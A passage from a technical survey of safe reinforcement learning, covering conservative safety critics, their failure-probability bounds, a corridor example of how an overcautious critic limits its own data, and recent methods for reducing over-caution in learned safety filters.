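Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound for every policy update during training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's failure probability is at most

τ + ζ − B/(1 − γ) + √(2ρ)·γ·m/(1 − γ)².

- ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more data.
- B is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the additional risk of the new policy's actions.
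- ρ limits how far a policy may change in one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- m is the largest change in risk, in any state, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one.

The failure probability stays below τ if the overestimate B is large enough to outweigh the sampling error and the effect of the policy change. With the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400·m and the overestimate subtracts 100·B, so B must be at least 14 times m even without sampling error. The only guaranteed limit on m is 2, and at that value B would have to be at least 28. But the critic's values stay at or below 1, so B cannot exceed 2. At these settings, the theorem guarantees that the failure probability stays below τ only if each update changes the risk very little in every state.

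The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the test. The practical version breaks this assumption when none of the 100 actions passes, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this happens early in training. Waiting for an action that passes would not solve the problem, because a critic that overestimates danger too much would stop the agent altogether.

Another theorem covers the case where τ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t over successive rounds t. If B is large enough, the total number of failures in T steps then grows at most like √(SAT). As with SRF-UCRL, failures become rarer but may never stop.

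The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The baselines were an unconstrained method, the same method with a fixed penalty for failures, CPO, and a critic that measured uncertainty with an ensemble of networks. All had a limit of 0.03, and the results covered four random seeds.

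CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with the earlier safe methods, with similar or better task rewards. CPO and the ensemble critic also approached zero failures, but later in training. With τ = 0, CSC still failed quite often at first because its critic was inaccurate. Failures fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the true safety values in a simple deterministic system and confirmed that this loss overestimates risk as intended. However, Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so their results do not show how much overestimation is needed.

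### Replacing the reward with novelty

All three methods were tested with task rewards. Their critics use only failure signals, so the filter, the recovery policy and the conservative loss can all work without a task reward. Removing the reward mainly changes where the agent goes.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that add an exploration bonus to their task reward. Without a task reward, an agent has only the bonus to pursue. An agent with a task repeatedly returns to promising routes, so its critic gets plenty of data where accuracy matters most, whereas an agent that seeks novelty leaves a region once it has enough data there and moves to the states where its critic has the least data.

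SQRL's fourth assumption then fails unless pretraining covered the whole environment. The running robot needed estimates only for slightly faster versions of movements it already knew, but a novelty bonus rewards a robot for movements unlike any it has tried.

*SHAPO* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents with a reward. Early in training, these agents inevitably visit unfamiliar states, where their learned estimates are unreliable. The paper's method guards each policy update against errors in these estimates. This reduced the total number of failures in simulated tasks, and guarding the policy's updates mattered more than guarding the critic's. An agent with a novelty bonus would in effect remain in this early period until it ran out of unfamiliar states.

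The conservative loss also counteracts a novelty bonus. It raises the estimated risk most for actions that the policy favours but that are missing from the data, and these are the actions a novelty bonus rewards. As the bonus draws the agent more strongly to the crossing, the critic's estimate of the crossing's risk rises.

### How a critic shapes its own data

A critic-based filter determines which actions the agent can try, and the critic is trained on the results, so an early error can perpetuate itself.

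Suppose the corridor agent uses the simplest critic, with γ = 1, which estimates the risk of crossing as the share of past attempts that ended in the pit. The estimate starts at zero, so the critic allows the crossing, and the novelty bonus sends the agent there immediately. Like SRF-UCRL, the critic gives no protection until the first fall.

With τ = 0.05, a fall within the first 19 attempts raises the estimate above the limit, and the critic then blocks the crossing permanently. The probability of such a fall is 86 per cent. Blocking the crossing is the right decision for this limit, but it leaves the planner with at most 19 of the 860 attempts it needs for an accurate estimate.

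With τ = 0.15, the crossing is safe enough, since its true risk is 0.1. But there is a 47 per cent chance that the agent falls within its first six attempts, which raises the estimate to at least one in six and makes the critic block the crossing. The agent then makes no further attempts, so the estimate can never come back down. If the agent is lucky at first, the estimate is too low, but the agent keeps crossing and later falls correct it. Underestimating the risk therefore causes falls but is temporary, while overestimating it can permanently reduce coverage.

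Like a robust shield, a critic that overestimates risk can block the crossing before the first attempt, which prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct the estimate. Cells 4 to 6 then stay unexplored whether the true risk is 0.1 or zero.

It is hard to predict which of these errors a neural network will make. Moving right is harmless in cells 1 and 2, so the network may generalise and rate it harmless in cell 3 as well. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) warns that learned filters can confidently classify unfamiliar dangers as safe, and treats the uncertainty of the agent's learned model as a sign of possible hazards. This would protect the corridor agent from its first fall. But a novelty bonus rewards the same uncertainty, so it would push the agent towards the places the filter blocks.

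Data from outside this loop can break it. SQRL gets such data from pretraining, and Recovery RL gets them from recorded violations. In one of Ascari and colleagues' navigation tasks, learning the critic during the task cut total violations by 87 and 83 per cent compared with two methods that also chose among courses of action but had no shield. A pretrained critic brought violations close to zero. For the corridor, a record of past crossings would help both the critic and the planner, but some of those crossings would have ended in falls.

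A designer can also give the critic examples of safe actions. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) starts its critic with a small set of states and actions known to be safe, near a pendulum's upright position. The agent had far fewer failures during training than one with an earlier critic, and its final policy was both safe and varied. It still had some failures, which are unavoidable for any agent whose prior knowledge does not determine which unfamiliar actions are safe.

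If occasional failures are acceptable, the agent could ignore the critic in a small share of its episodes, much as PF-CSTRL mixes a risky candidate with its baseline. The critic can then use data from those episodes to lower danger estimates that are too high.

### Limiting caution to where it is needed

Several papers from 2025 try to make safe agents less cautious. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in overly cautious behaviour. They add learned information about each state's safety to the policy's input, which improved task performance and reduced violations during training. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that critics become too conservative when rewards are rare. Its method learns a representation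 that separates safe from unsafe states, then uses a critic to replace unsafe actions.

*Safe But Not Sorry*, also from 2025, addresses over-caution in the critic itself. Methods that often violate the limit can produce a critic whose values hardly differ between actions. The policy improves by following the slope of these values, so a flat critic gives it no clear direction. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is most cautious in regions that are uncertain and costly, and keeps clear slopes in safe ones. In experiments with agents that received a task reward, USC cut violations by about 40 per cent with similar or higher rewards, and reduced the error in the critic's slopes by about 83 per cent.

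USC should help a reward-free agent move freely through regions it has already learned are safe. It is less likely to help the agent reach the far side of the corridor, because USC adds caution where the agent is uncertain, and an untried crossing is uncertain.

### Critics from 2026

A filter that works well makes failures rare, and a critic trained mostly on recent data may then get worse at predicting them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps failures in a separate store and draws a fixed share of every training batch from it. The critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of time steps by averaging the most pessimistic predictions from an ensemble of networks.

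Looking further ahead helped up to a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, which gave the best compromise. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which led to more interventions and lower rewards. On a walking task, the robot succeeded more often under noise, pushes and uneven terrain with the full method than with a standard method or another learned safety filter.

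The filter changes an unsafe action by the smallest amount that satisfies its test, but corrects less where the ensemble disagrees. The size of the correction is proportional to

1/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ),

where a is the slope of the safety estimate with respect to the action, σ is the ensemble's standard deviation and λ is a penalty weight. If ‖a‖ and λ are both 1, a standard deviation of 1 halves the correction. This could be a weakness for an agent that seeks novelty, because it would spend much of its time in states where the networks disagree. The pessimistic average makes interventions more likely there, but this rule makes each of them weaker.

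*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, also from 2026, adjusts the filter instead of the critic. Its method, ACoFi, changes the threshold at which the safe policy takes over, based on observed errors in its safety predictions. This can correct a threshold that is too loose or too strict for actions the agent takes. But when the filter blocks a crossing, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

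*Arrive and Survive* (2026) comes closer to exploration without a task reward. Its agent learns to reach many goals from its own experience, with a single bit that signals failure. The standard version of this approach, contrastive reinforcement learning, compares the future states that different actions lead to. It does not account for the future lost when a failure ends the episode, so it overrates dangerous routes. The paper's method, Safe-CRL, adjusts the estimates to account for the chance of survival. In navigation and walking tasks, its agents survived more often and reached more goals, but in difficult tasks they could still cover the possible goals unevenly.
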